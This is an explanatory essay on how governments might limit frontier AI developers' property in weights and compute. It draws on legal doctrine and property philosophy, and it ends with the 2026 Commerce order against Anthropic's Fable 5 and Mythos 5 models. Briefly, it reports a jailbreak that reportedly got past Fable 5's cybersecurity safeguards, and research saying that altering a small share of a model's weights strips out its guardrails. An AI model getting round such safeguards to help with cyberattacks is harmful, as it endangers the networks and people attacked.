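# Limiting Developers' Property Rights over Frontier AI Models and Compute

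## What an AI developer owns and how ownership can be limited

A frontier AI model is a model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Few companies build them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number at five to ten in the United States and the cost of a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These companies control the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the working model. The companies also own or rent compute, which means the chips and data centers used to train and run models, and the processing capacity they provide.

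Some governments and researchers want to limit what the companies may do with these assets in order to prevent harm, such as large cyberattacks or help in making biological weapons. Others want to stop a few firms from controlling a technology that everyone else may come to depend on. The proposals range from requiring a company to publish a summary of its training data to having the state take over the company. Whether a government may impose a given limit, and whether it must compensate the developer, depends a good deal on what the developer owns and which part of that ownership the limit removes.

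### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights that the law can grant or withdraw separately. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* entry gives the eleven "standard incidents" of ownership that the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed in 1961. An owner may possess a thing and keep others off it, use it, manage it (decide who else may use it and how), take the income from it, consume or destroy it, and transfer it to someone else. Honoré also included security against expropriation and, as a duty, a prohibition on harmful use. Most later theorists drop that duty because everyone must avoid harming others, whatever they own. On either view an owner has no right to do harm, so it matters a lot whether a particular model really is dangerous.

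The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) explains that some critics of the bundle picture hold that property is a real relation between a person and a thing, and that dividing it into separate rights hides its importance for a free society. Many who keep the picture still treat the right to exclude others as the main right in the bundle. The picture is useful to someone drafting a limit mainly because the drafter must specify which right the limit removes and for how long.

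Small limits on ownership can add up. The owner of a building in a historic district may not be allowed to demolish it but can still use it as a shop, a home or a hotel, and most people would still call it private property. If public agencies made most of the other decisions about the building, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests, the "owner" would be closer to a steward of society's choices. An AI developer could end up in that position through many modest rules, even if no single rule looked like nationalization.

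### What one developer holds

Tarn is an invented company with one frontier model, whose weights it stores on its own encrypted servers. Its staff wrote most of its code. It trained the model on text from the public web, a licensed news archive and labels that contractors wrote for it. It owns 20,000 chips in a building it leases and rents another 80,000 from a cloud company. Its founders hold 40 percent of the shares, the cloud company holds 15 percent, and investment funds hold the other 45 percent.

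| Asset | What protects it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trade secret law and contract; copyright is doubtful | Tarn |
| Code | Copyright where a person wrote it; trade secret law while it stays private; patents on some specific methods | Tarn |
| Training data | Copyright in the individual works; trade secret law and contract for the collection | Authors and publishers own the works; Tarn holds the collection and the labels |
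| Know-how | Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements | Tarn, though its employees carry it in their heads |
| Chips | Ordinary ownership of movable goods | Tarn owns 20,000; the cloud company owns 80,000 |
| Data center | Title to land, or a lease | A landlord, with Tarn as tenant |
| Cloud capacity | A contract | The cloud company owes it to Tarn |
| Shares | Company law | Founders, cloud company and funds |

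The entries for code, weights, data and know-how follow US law as lawyers at Sidley Austin describe it in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). They write that no single right covers "an AI system" and that protection attaches to its components. Copyright in code depends on a human author, so if Tarn let a model write its software without much human direction, it would have a weaker claim to that software. Know-how raises a similar question, because AI systems can already produce valuable secrets. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* treats the ownership of those secrets as an issue that has not yet arisen in trade secret law.

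Shares need separate treatment because they belong to Tarn's investors, while the weights belong to Tarn itself. An order to delete the weights applies to the company and affects investors only through the value of their shares. By contrast, a rule requiring the cloud company to sell its 15 percent stake would leave Tarn's assets unchanged.

Limits on compute are the most likely to fall on the wrong party, because many developers rent much of their compute. OpenAI trained its earlier GPT models on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic has bought capacity from Amazon and Google. If a regulator shut down the cluster that holds Tarn's 80,000 rented chips, the cloud company would lose the use of its hardware, and Tarn would lose a contractual claim to processing time. The two would then argue over who bears the loss. If the regulator only ordered Tarn to stop training, the cloud company could rent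 the same chips to a rival. A regulator worried about the total amount of frontier training therefore has to address the owner of the hardware as well as the developer.

### Why the weights rest on secrecy

Tarn's weights are its most valuable asset, and its legal title to them is thin.

US copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington refused copyright for an image that the AI developer Stephen Thaler attributed to his own system. The court did not hold that everything people make with AI is ineligible for copyright, according to IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the case on March 2, 2026 (Emory Law, *Human and Nonhuman Authorship in Thaler v. Perlmutter*). The case concerned an image, so applying it to model weights is an argument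 by analogy.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights have no human author. A developer's staff choose the data, architecture and training method, but an automated and partly random process then adjusts billions of numbers that no one chooses individually. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI to a client who tells a commissioned artist what to make but does not make the work. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's staff are at least as far removed from the finished weights as that person is from the AI's output. They add that even if a court found a human author, copyright would not protect the weights, because it does not extend to a process or method of operation and weights are entirely functional.

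The best argument for copyright in model weights is an analogy to ordinary software. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, although people do not normally write or read it. Someone who downloads a weights file copies the whole thing, just as a software pirate copies a whole program. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from source code that a programmer wrote by hand, and that weights have no equivalent source code. This distinction seems right, but high-level control over training might still be enough to count as authorship. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* presents that argument in a European context, along with the objection that developers often cannot predict or interpret the resulting weights.

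No US decision had squarely established copyright in weights by mid-2026, according to Chambers. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta once sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

Other intellectual property rights protect weights little better. Bare numbers are unlikely to qualify for a patent. The United States has no separate right in databases. The European Union grants a 15-year right to a maker who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents, and the Kluwer article makes a case that weights qualify. But the EU's Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material and excludes money spent on creating new material, and training looks a lot like creation. One answer is that training organizes information already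 present in the data. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) also presents the database right as arguable, but its main thesis is that weights may amount to a copy or derivative of the protected works in the training data, which would give authors and publishers a claim over the file. In any case, only persons and companies based in the EU can hold the database right, so an American Tarn would get nothing from it.

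That leaves trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It covers numbers, such as a model's weights, and lasts as long as the secret does. It doesn't protect against competitors who reach the same result independently or reverse-engineer it, for instance by training a cheaper model on the original model's answers (distillation). According to *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), secrecy can work particularly well when outsiders see only a system's output.

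Publication ends the right. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) contrasts this with copyright and patents, which survive disclosure. An order to publish Tarn's weights would therefore destroy its legal right in them, but a confidential inspection would not. If Tarn released the weights voluntarily, it could attach a license, but a license normally depends on a right that the licensor could otherwise enforce, and contract terms bind only the people who agreed to them.

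Trade secret rights give a developer weak protection against competitors but stronger protection against the state. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are private property under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

### Limits from light to heavy

The table applies nine kinds of limit to Tarn, in rough order of weight.

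| Limit | What it would mean for Tarn | Right it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a description of the training data | Excluding others from information |
| Inspection | Let government evaluators test the model in confidence | Exclusive possession, briefly |
| Conditions on use | Offer the model only with certain safeguards switched on | Use and management |
| Suspension | Stop serving the model for 90 days | Use and income |
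| Deletion | Erase the weights and every backup | Possession and everything that depends on it |
| Mandated access | Let rivals use the model on set terms | Excluding others; choosing customers and prices |
| Separation | Give up either the model business or the data center business | Holding both assets; choosing when to sell |
| Public shares | Give or sell the state a 10 percent stake | Shareholders' income and votes |
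| Nationalization | Pass the whole company to the state | The entire bundle, including security against expropriation |

The order is only a guide. Deletion destroys an asset, while mandated access leaves it working and may bring in fees. Access is listed below deletion because it can force the developer to let others use its property for years. A limit's duration and timing matter as much as its type. A 90-day suspension could ruin a company whose model will be out of date within a year, while a small public stake bought at the market price might hardly affect anyone.

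One policy can also limit different rights depending on when it applies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines approval rules like those for aircraft and medicines, under which a developer must demonstrate safety before it proceeds. It considers approval at three points: before training, before the release of weights, and before customers get access through an API (a connection that lets outside software query the model). A refusal before training stops Tarn from using its own chips and data to make a new model. A refusal before release stops Tarn from giving away copies of the weights, which matters little if Tarn meant to keep them secret. A refusal of API access cuts off the income from that access.

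Lawmakers must also choose whether a rule applies to models above some size, to a use such as medical advice, or to a company. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute has become a poor proxy for capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same month, almost certainly fell below that threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to developers whose total spending on research or compute is large enough, and would regulate the whole company, including how it guards its algorithmic secrets. This would cover the know-how in Tarn's inventory, which a rule about a single model would miss. It would not cover a buyer of Tarn's weights who spends little on research, so a limit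 meant to bind whoever holds the weights needs its own clause.

### Three ways to protect a right

Once we know which right a limit affects, we still have to decide how the law should protect that right when someone else wants it. The standard vocabulary comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). It starts with the entitlement, which is the law's decision about which of two conflicting parties prevails, such as a factory that wants to pollute or a neighbor who wants clean air. The law can then protect the winner with three kinds of rule.

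Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. This rule protects Tarn's secret weights against a rival who wants a copy from Tarn, so Tarn can refuse even an offer of ten billion dollars.

A liability rule lets someone take or destroy an entitlement if they pay a value set by a state body. If a statute let rivals query Tarn's model for a fee set by a regulator, Tarn would have to accept that fee even if it would have charged double.

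An inalienability rule, such as a ban on selling frontier weights abroad, forbids a transfer even when both buyer and seller are willing. Under that ban, Tarn could still use the weights and earn money from them, but could not sell them to a foreign buyer at any price. Calabresi and Melamed point out that such a rule both protects an entitlement and limits what the holder was given in the first place.

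Most assets fall under a mixture of these rules. A property rule protects a house against private buyers, a liability rule applies when the government takes it for a road, and an inalienability rule bars its sale while the owner is too drunk to consent. Tarn's weights could fall under all three rules at once, depending on who wants them and for what purpose.

Before the state chooses a rule to protect an entitlement, it has to decide who holds the entitlement. Calabresi and Melamed observe that society can give people a freedom and then pay them to use less of it, or it can make them buy the freedom from the government. Suppose Tarn starts out entitled to train any model it likes, and a property or liability rule protects that entitlement. A government that wants to stop a training run then has to pay Tarn. If instead nobody may start a run of that size without a license, Tarn has to ask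 for one and perhaps pay a fee. If the run doesn't happen, Tarn is richer under the first arrangement and the public is richer under the second. For efficiency, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost of an uncertain activity on whoever can best weigh its benefits against its harms. For a new model that will often be the developer, which knows the system better than any outsider but also has the most to gain from deciding that the risk is small.

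### Safety and competition can pull apart

Suppose Tarn's model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and no rival has anything close to it. A safety regulator will want few copies, no release of the weights, vetted customers, and safeguards that stay on. Mark and Scher take this position, and would allow release only once the government can assure the public that a model is safe. A competition authority looking at the same facts may want more parties to have the model, through access for rivals or, at the extreme, publication. Publication is close to irreversible, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. People who download the weights may also be able to remove the safeguards. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing just 3 percent of a model's weights was enough to strip out its safety guardrails.

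Developers' terms of use contain the same conflict. Henderson and Lemley found that the major developers' terms prohibit harmful uses such as impersonation and disinformation, and that many also bar customers from training competing models on the outputs. They consider the bars on competitors bad policy and many of the safety terms worthwhile, but doubtful ownership makes both harder to enforce. If a legislature granted copyright in weights to strengthen the safety terms, Tarn could more easily act against people who misuse its model, but also against rivals. Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes that distinguish good uses from bad and restrict the bad ones directly.

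Separation has a similar drawback. If Tarn had to sell its 20,000 chips to an independent operator, rivals might get a fairer chance to rent them, but Tarn's weights would then run on someone else's machines, where more people could steal them. Safety rules can also weaken competition. A safety license that costs tens of millions of dollars would protect Tarn from smaller challengers, though a spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would reduce that problem by exempting small firms.

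The two aims do not always conflict. Confidential inspection can inform both regulators without depriving rivals of anything. API access, with the weights on Tarn's servers and the safeguards on, gives competitors part of what they want at a lower risk than publishing the weights. It also leaves them dependent on a system that Tarn controls.

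## Moral arguments for and against limiting developers' property

A legislature can change the law that protects Tarn's weights, so it needs reasons beyond the current law for changing or keeping it. Philosophers developed most of the relevant arguments with land, wages and taxes in mind. Some hold that people can earn ownership before any government exists, while others treat ownership as a set of rules that a society may rewrite when they turn out badly. A frontier model is a difficult case for both views because it is trained on text from millions of strangers and might hurt people who never dealt with its owner.

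### Labor and entitlement

Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), held that people own their labor and that someone who mixes labor with an unowned thing comes to own the thing. For Tarn the argument would run:

1. People own their labor.
2. A person who mixes labor with something unowned comes to own it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others.
3. Tarn's staff mixed their labor with publicly available text to make the weights, and agreed that Tarn would keep the result.
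4. Therefore Tarn owns the weights, and nobody may take or control them without its consent.

Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a standard modern defense of strong property rights, doubted that people come to own a thing just by mixing their labor with it. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice without gaining the sea. Labor often makes a thing more valuable, but the laborer might be entitled only to the added value. This is a problem for Tarn because part of the weights' value comes from text that other people wrote.

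Nozick based his own defense on how people came to own things. In his view, people are entitled to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it, and to what they received voluntarily from someone entitled to it. He thought that any injustice behind a holding must be corrected, but that it does not matter how unequal the outcome is. He imagined money starting out distributed in whatever way the reader thinks is fair. A million fans then each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to part with it, so Nozick saw no grounds for anyone else to complain. If 50 million subscribers each pay Tarn $20 a month, its $12 billion a year looks just as legitimate.

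The example supports Tarn's claim to its income better than it supports any claim to do as it likes with its model. Nozick described a property right as a right to choose among permitted options. He could leave his knife wherever he wanted, except in someone's chest. The example also assumes that every earlier step was fair. If Tarn obtained part of its training text unlawfully, Nozick's theory calls for rectification, which means estimating what everyone would have held if Tarn had obeyed the law. Nozick admitted he knew of no thorough treatment of that problem.

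Nozick also kept a version of Locke's condition about leaving enough for others. An owner may not make people worse off by taking away something they could previously use freely. Someone who holds the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, even if he got it by buying out the other owners. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because the chemicals are still there for everyone else. Tarn's weights look more like the drug, since rivals can still train on the same public web pages. Nozick also thought that a patent should not stop people who make the same invention independently, and trade secret law already permits independent invention.

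Chips are more like water, because a rival can't use a chip while Tarn is using it. A company that bought nearly all the advanced chips might therefore break Nozick's condition. But Nozick measured the harm against a very low baseline, roughly how people would live if nobody could own natural resources. He expected the condition to matter only in catastrophes, so a company that only made cloud computing expensive would be far from breaking it.

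### Investment and experiment

Other defenders of secure ownership care less about how Tarn acquired its assets than about what happens if developers can't count on keeping them.

1. A frontier model costs a great deal before it earns anything.
2. Investors won't pay for one unless they expect to keep enough of the return.
3. Limits on ownership reduce the expected return.
4. The public benefits from the models that investors pay for.
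5. Therefore limits on ownership make the public worse off.

The conclusion follows only for limits heavy enough to stop a worthwhile investment. Suppose investors can spend $1 billion on a model that they expect to bring in $1.5 billion. A 20 percent chance that the state will seize it without payment cuts the expected return to $1.2 billion, so they may still invest. A 40 percent chance cuts it to $900 million, and they won't. A safety test known in advance could cost them much less than a vague threat of seizure. And if the model endangers outsiders, investors may already be spending too much, because they receive the profits while other people bear part of the risk.

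Secure ownership also spreads decisions among more people. Nozick observed that where separate owners control resources, someone with a new idea doesn't have to persuade one particular person or committee, and an unpopular worker can look for another employer. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, make a similar case against public stakes in AI companies. They compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996 and recall headlines that treated MySpace and Yahoo as lasting winners. Their comparison is a good reason to keep governments from picking a champion, but a weaker reason to leave every experiment alone, since MySpace's decline cost its owners money without endangering the public. Private ownership also spreads decisions less widely in frontier AI than in most industries because there are so few developers.

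### The ban on harmful use

Honoré's prohibition on harmful use gives a short argument for limits:

1. Ownership does not include a right to use a thing harmfully.
2. Running or selling access to a certain model is a harmful use.
3. Therefore a government that stops this use takes nothing the developer owned, and owes the developer nothing.

Few people would dispute the first premise, whether or not they tie the duty to ownership. It is harder to show that Tarn's use is harmful. If Tarn runs a model that breaks into hospital networks, the use is clearly harmful. If Tarn sells access and one customer in a million breaks into a hospital, the customer did the harm and Tarn made it easier. If Tarn merely stores weights that a thief might steal, it has not used them harmfully. One could widen the duty to cover any ownership that raises the risk to others. On that reading, laws that made landlords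 delay enforcing rent during the Covid-19 pandemic only enforced a duty they already had as owners. But owning a car or a dog also raises the risk to others, so the wider duty needs a threshold.

Even with a threshold, the argument supports only limits that reduce the danger. It could justify safeguards, a suspension or, in an extreme case, deletion, but it can't justify forcing Tarn to license its model to rivals or hand over shares unless the new users or owners would make the model safer. Someone who favors those measures in order to spread the benefits of AI needs a different argument.

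### A training run that might go wrong

Nozick devoted a chapter to acts that might hurt someone but probably won't. He saw no principled way to choose how high the probability of a harm multiplied by its size must be before an act violates someone's rights, since people who believe in natural rights usually think that stealing even a penny does. He considered three ways a society could treat a risky act. It could forbid the act, allow it and make the person compensate anyone they actually harm, or allow it and make the person compensate everyone they put at risk.

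Suppose Tarn plans a training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people. The figures are invented, and nobody can reliably measure such a probability. The expected toll is 100 deaths, or $1 billion in harm if each death counts as a loss of $10 million.

Compensation after an accident would not work, because the dead could not collect and the damage would come to $10 trillion. If Tarn is worth $50 billion, it would go bankrupt after paying half of one percent of the damage. Since Tarn can't lose more than it has, it also has a financial reason to treat a 1 in 10,000 risk as a $5 million cost (1 in 10,000 of $50 billion) instead of a $1 billion cost (1 in 10,000 of $10 trillion). Nozick recognized that when people are free to take risks they can't pay for, others bear the cost.

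Paying everyone at risk in advance seems fairer, but $1 billion split among eight billion people is about 12 cents each, and finding and paying them all would cost far more. Nozick also argued for forbidding some acts because people fear them even when promised full compensation. People fear having an arm broken, for example, though they might not worry much about losing their car for a while. This reason for forbidding an act also applies to a training run that might kill people.

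If the government forbids the run, it might owe Tarn compensation. Nozick proposed that people who forbid a risky act for their own safety must compensate for the disadvantage they impose. His example was someone with epilepsy whom the law bars from driving. The people who gain safety owe him something, such as the cost of taxis, because driving is an ordinary and important activity and he might never have hurt anyone. But they owe nothing to a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous but efficient process and can still make money another way. On Nozick's view, compensation is for being worse off than in the normal situation, not for losing the most profitable option.

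Tarn's position looks like the manufacturer's. Few people train frontier models, and Tarn can go on selling the one it has, so on Nozick's view it could not claim the profit it expected from the run. Compensation would be more plausible for a rule that stopped ordinary people from running small models on their own computers, because that would be closer to the driving ban. Supporters of right-to-compute statutes want to prevent such rules. Tarn would also have a better claim if the government stopped its run but let rivals carry out equally dangerous ones. Nozick conceded that the answer can depend on how one describes the act, since the manufacturer's process is both an unusual technique and a way of earning a living.

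Many small risks can also add up. If ten developers each carry out ten runs like Tarn's every year, the chance of at least one accident is about 1 percent a year. Each developer would like the others to hold back while it continues. Nozick thought that no private group had the right to decide who may continue, and he found no good way to decide this without a central authority. This gives even someone who dislikes regulation a moral reason to support a public licensing body.

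Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick conceded too much. Warren draws on an objection by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard that once people may use force against others because they fear a risk, they may stop almost anything. The danger of excessive prohibition is greatest when nobody knows how large the risk is, because Nozick allowed people to prohibit a procedure when they merely lacked information about whether it was reliable. Regulators will often lack that information about frontier training.

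Warren would permit force against aggression that has begun, such as an armed robber entering a house, but not against conduct that only makes a crime more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. Warren admits that this test does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and a training run is more like an experiment than a robbery. Some natural-rights theorists make an exception for imminent catastrophe. A 1 in 10,000 risk is hardly imminent, so a strict believer in natural rights could oppose a ban on Tarn's run and still support shutting down a model that had begun an attack. Rothbard's objection shows that fear alone is a poor ground for coercion. A regulator could meet much of that objection if it had to produce evidence of danger and used a short pause to gather it before considering a permanent ban.

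### Property as a convention

Murphy and Nagel (2002), in *The Myth of Ownership*, deny that people have a share of wealth that is already theirs before the law takes some of it. They were writing about taxes. The tax system is part of the set of laws that creates property, so they think it is a mistake to treat a person's pretax income as their own and then ask how much of it the government may remove. The same reasoning applies to Tarn:

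1. Property rights are the product of laws and conventions.
2. Nobody has a moral claim to property that is independent of those laws and conventions.
3. Therefore a new limit does not take something that was already Tarn's. It changes the rules, and the test is whether the rules as a whole are just.

Anthony de Jasay, a critic of this school, rejects the first premise. According to Hart's *Editor's Introduction to "Property and its Enemies"*, Jasay draws on David Hume to argue that individual property rights come before the state. This is easier to believe of a hut, since the neighbors can tell who built it and who lives there without a statute, than of a file of numbers that anyone could copy without removing the original. Tarn can lock the file away without help from the law, but its right to stop a rival from using a stolen copy comes from trade secret law. The convention view therefore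 fits weights better than chips or buildings.

A hostile review in Reason (2003) describes the book's premise as the claim that modern affluence would be impossible without government services such as the protection of property. That could be true without entitling officials to impose any limit they choose. Rules that let a government change the terms after a company has spent $1 billion might themselves be unjust, because people need to be able to plan. Murphy and Nagel remove one objection to limits, that any limit takes what belongs to the owner, but they do not give a reason to cap Tarn's chips or share out its profits. A government would still have to show that such a measure makes the whole system fairer.

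### Humanity's collective knowledge

Senator Bernie Sanders offers a reason for sharing the profits. In June 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presented his case for a bill that would give the public half of the stock in the largest AI companies. The core of it is:

1. AI is based on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people.
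2. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it.
3. Therefore the public should own part of the companies that profit from AI.

Sanders adds elsewhere that the companies mostly used this work without permission or payment and in effect stole it. The law professor Ilya Somin quotes that passage in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* and replies that the collective-knowledge argument "could justify confiscating virtually any property." Houses, cars and refrigerators depend on earlier science, and Somin's own work on democracy draws on ideas from ancient Greece. He says AI companies add something new to what they inherit, and if they broke copyright law, the authors should sue for damages. Giving the federal government the stock would transfer the illegal profit to it and leave the authors with nothing.

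Somin is right about the argument in that form. To save it, Sanders's supporters would have to identify a relevant difference between an AI model and a refrigerator.

One difference is that a refrigerator company uses scientific ideas that nobody owns, while Tarn copies sentences that people wrote. But this gives a claim only to the people who wrote them, not to a farmer who never published anything. Left-libertarian philosophers, who think that people own their talents but not natural resources, would probably also have difficulty justifying a claim for the farmer, because writing is a product of talent. Very old books might count as a common inheritance, but Tarn's rivals can use them as freely as Tarn can.

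The number of contributors is a better distinction. Suppose that a fair fee for Tarn's training text would be $500 million and that 100 million people wrote it. Each of them is due $5, which nobody would sue over. Nozick noticed the same problem with pollution. If a polluter costs everyone in the country twenty cents, no single person will go to court, however large the total is. He suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole group. A public fund could do the same job, which partly answers Somin's preference for lawsuits. But if Tarn is worth $50 billion, the $500 million that the fund would collect is 1 percent of the company, far less than half.

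Although refrigerators rely on physics, they do not put physicists out of work. An AI model, however, may take jobs from the illustrators and translators whose work was used to train it. Many people find that unfair, but Nozick would not have accepted it as a reason to limit property, since he did not count losses from ordinary competition. Even if it is a reason, helping the affected workers is a more direct remedy than public ownership.

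Finally, people may come to need AI as they need electricity. That could be a good reason for some kind of public control, but it doesn't depend on where the training data came from. It would apply just as strongly to a model trained only on text its developer had paid for.

### Private power and state power

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also objects that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" determine the future of AI with no democratic input. This objection justifies a limit on ownership only if control of frontier AI brings great power, a few private owners have that power, and the limit would leave it in safer hands.

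Somin disputes how much power the owners have. He points to several competing chatbots and the regular entry of new firms, and argues that owners can make money only by serving customers better or more cheaply than their rivals. Competition limits how badly a company can treat its customers, but it gives less protection to people who aren't customers, such as residents whose hospital someone might use a model to attack. It also doesn't give the public a say in what companies build.

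He is more persuasive about who would hold the power. He tells Sanders's supporters to ask whether they would want President Trump to control the industry, and warns them not to create powers they would fear in an opponent's hands. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the government's recent dispute with Anthropic. By their account, the company refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands, and the government labeled it a supply-chain risk when it could have just canceled the contract. Anthropic would presumably have found it harder to refuse a customer that was also a large shareholder. Huddleston and DeHaven also worry that the state could use its shares to influence what chatbots tell people or to get access to users' data. A regulator might also hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the state's investment.

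Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, is more open to public stakes but sees the same conflict of interest. A company might welcome a small public stake as protection from investigation. Kalash would therefore keep the stake passive, with voting rights capped or suspended, and place it in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. This would reduce the danger of political control but leave the founders in charge, so it would address Sanders's complaint about who gets the money but not the one about who makes the decisions.

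A government that gains control of frontier AI adds it to the army, the police and the power to tax, which no company has. But voters can remove a government, while Tarn's customers can't remove its founders. How these concerns balance depends on the kind of limit, because different limits move power to different places. Separating Tarn's model business from its data centers spreads control among more owners, and mandated access gives some of it to rivals. A clear ban on a dangerous use, enforced by courts, leaves officials little room to play favorites, whereas a license that a minister can withdraw at will gives the minister leverage over everything Tarn does. Somin himself accepts that there are legitimate arguments for restricting some uses, particularly in warfare and government surveillance. A person who fears both private and state power has reason to prefer limits on particular uses.

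### Questions to answer before choosing a limit

Suppose a regulator thinks that Tarn's next model could help criminals shut down power grids, and is considering whether to stop its release.

The regulator should first work out how large the harm could be and how sure it is. If a blackout could kill a million people, and estimates of its probability range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the expected toll ranges from 0.1 to 1,000 deaths. With a range that wide, a three-month pause to test the model is much easier to defend than a permanent ban. If the regulator's real aim is to share Tarn's profits, it should say so, because evidence about blackouts is irrelevant to that aim.

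The regulator then has to ask who would bear the harm. A customer who knowingly buys unreliable software has accepted some risk, but a patient on a ventilator in another country has not, and cannot vote in the regulator's country. The limit also has drawbacks, which may affect others besides Tarn, such as a utility that would have used the model to find and repair flaws in its own grid.

If a lesser limit, such as requiring Tarn to vet its customers, would reduce the risk almost as much as deleting the weights, then a safety argument can't justify deleting them. But the lesser limit has to work in practice. Conditions on use do little good after Tarn has published the weights, so a regulator that expects to rely on such conditions must act before publication.

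The hardest question is when the public should compensate a developer for limiting its property. The public has little reason to compensate a company for having to stop building something it knew was dangerous. The case for full payment is strong when the state takes over a safe and useful model for its benefits. An intermediate case is a developer that followed every rule, spent $1 billion, and then learned from new research that its model was dangerous. Honoré's ban on harmful use implies that the developer is owed nothing. The argument from investment supports paying it something, so that honest companies aren't afraid to start developing models. If the developer reported the danger as soon as it knew, the government could refund part of the $1 billion but pay nothing for the profit the developer had hoped to make.

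## Finding the legal power to suspend or direct a model

A good reason to stop Tarn's model doesn't give any official the power to stop it. A US agency can act only under authority that Congress or the Constitution has given it, and a court can set aside an order that goes further. An agency that wants to suspend a model, or to make a developer supply one, has five things to do:

1. Find a statute that covers this kind of act and check that it is still in force.
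2. Match the order to the statute's text: whom it covers, what it covers and for what purpose.
3. Give the developer notice and reasons, before acting if there is time.
4. Let the developer contest the decision in front of someone who didn't make it.
5. State what would bring the order to an end.

The Commerce Department rushed or skipped most of these steps on June 12, 2026, when it used export law against two models from the developer Anthropic.

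### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a license before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

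The order didn't cover American customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned both models off for everyone and left its other models running. An agency should find out in advance whether a developer can separate the users it wants to stop from the rest. If the developer can't, the agency is ordering a complete shutdown and has to justify one.

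In the letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. The public learned from others that the concern was a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, reported by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing capacity. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

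Some outsiders sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. However, the claim that older models could reproduce the results rests on Anthropic's own tests, and Amazon's researchers had both found the flaws and produced code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted, though, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process.

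### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which control goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a new control by publishing a rule. It can also send an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a stated activity and takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad.

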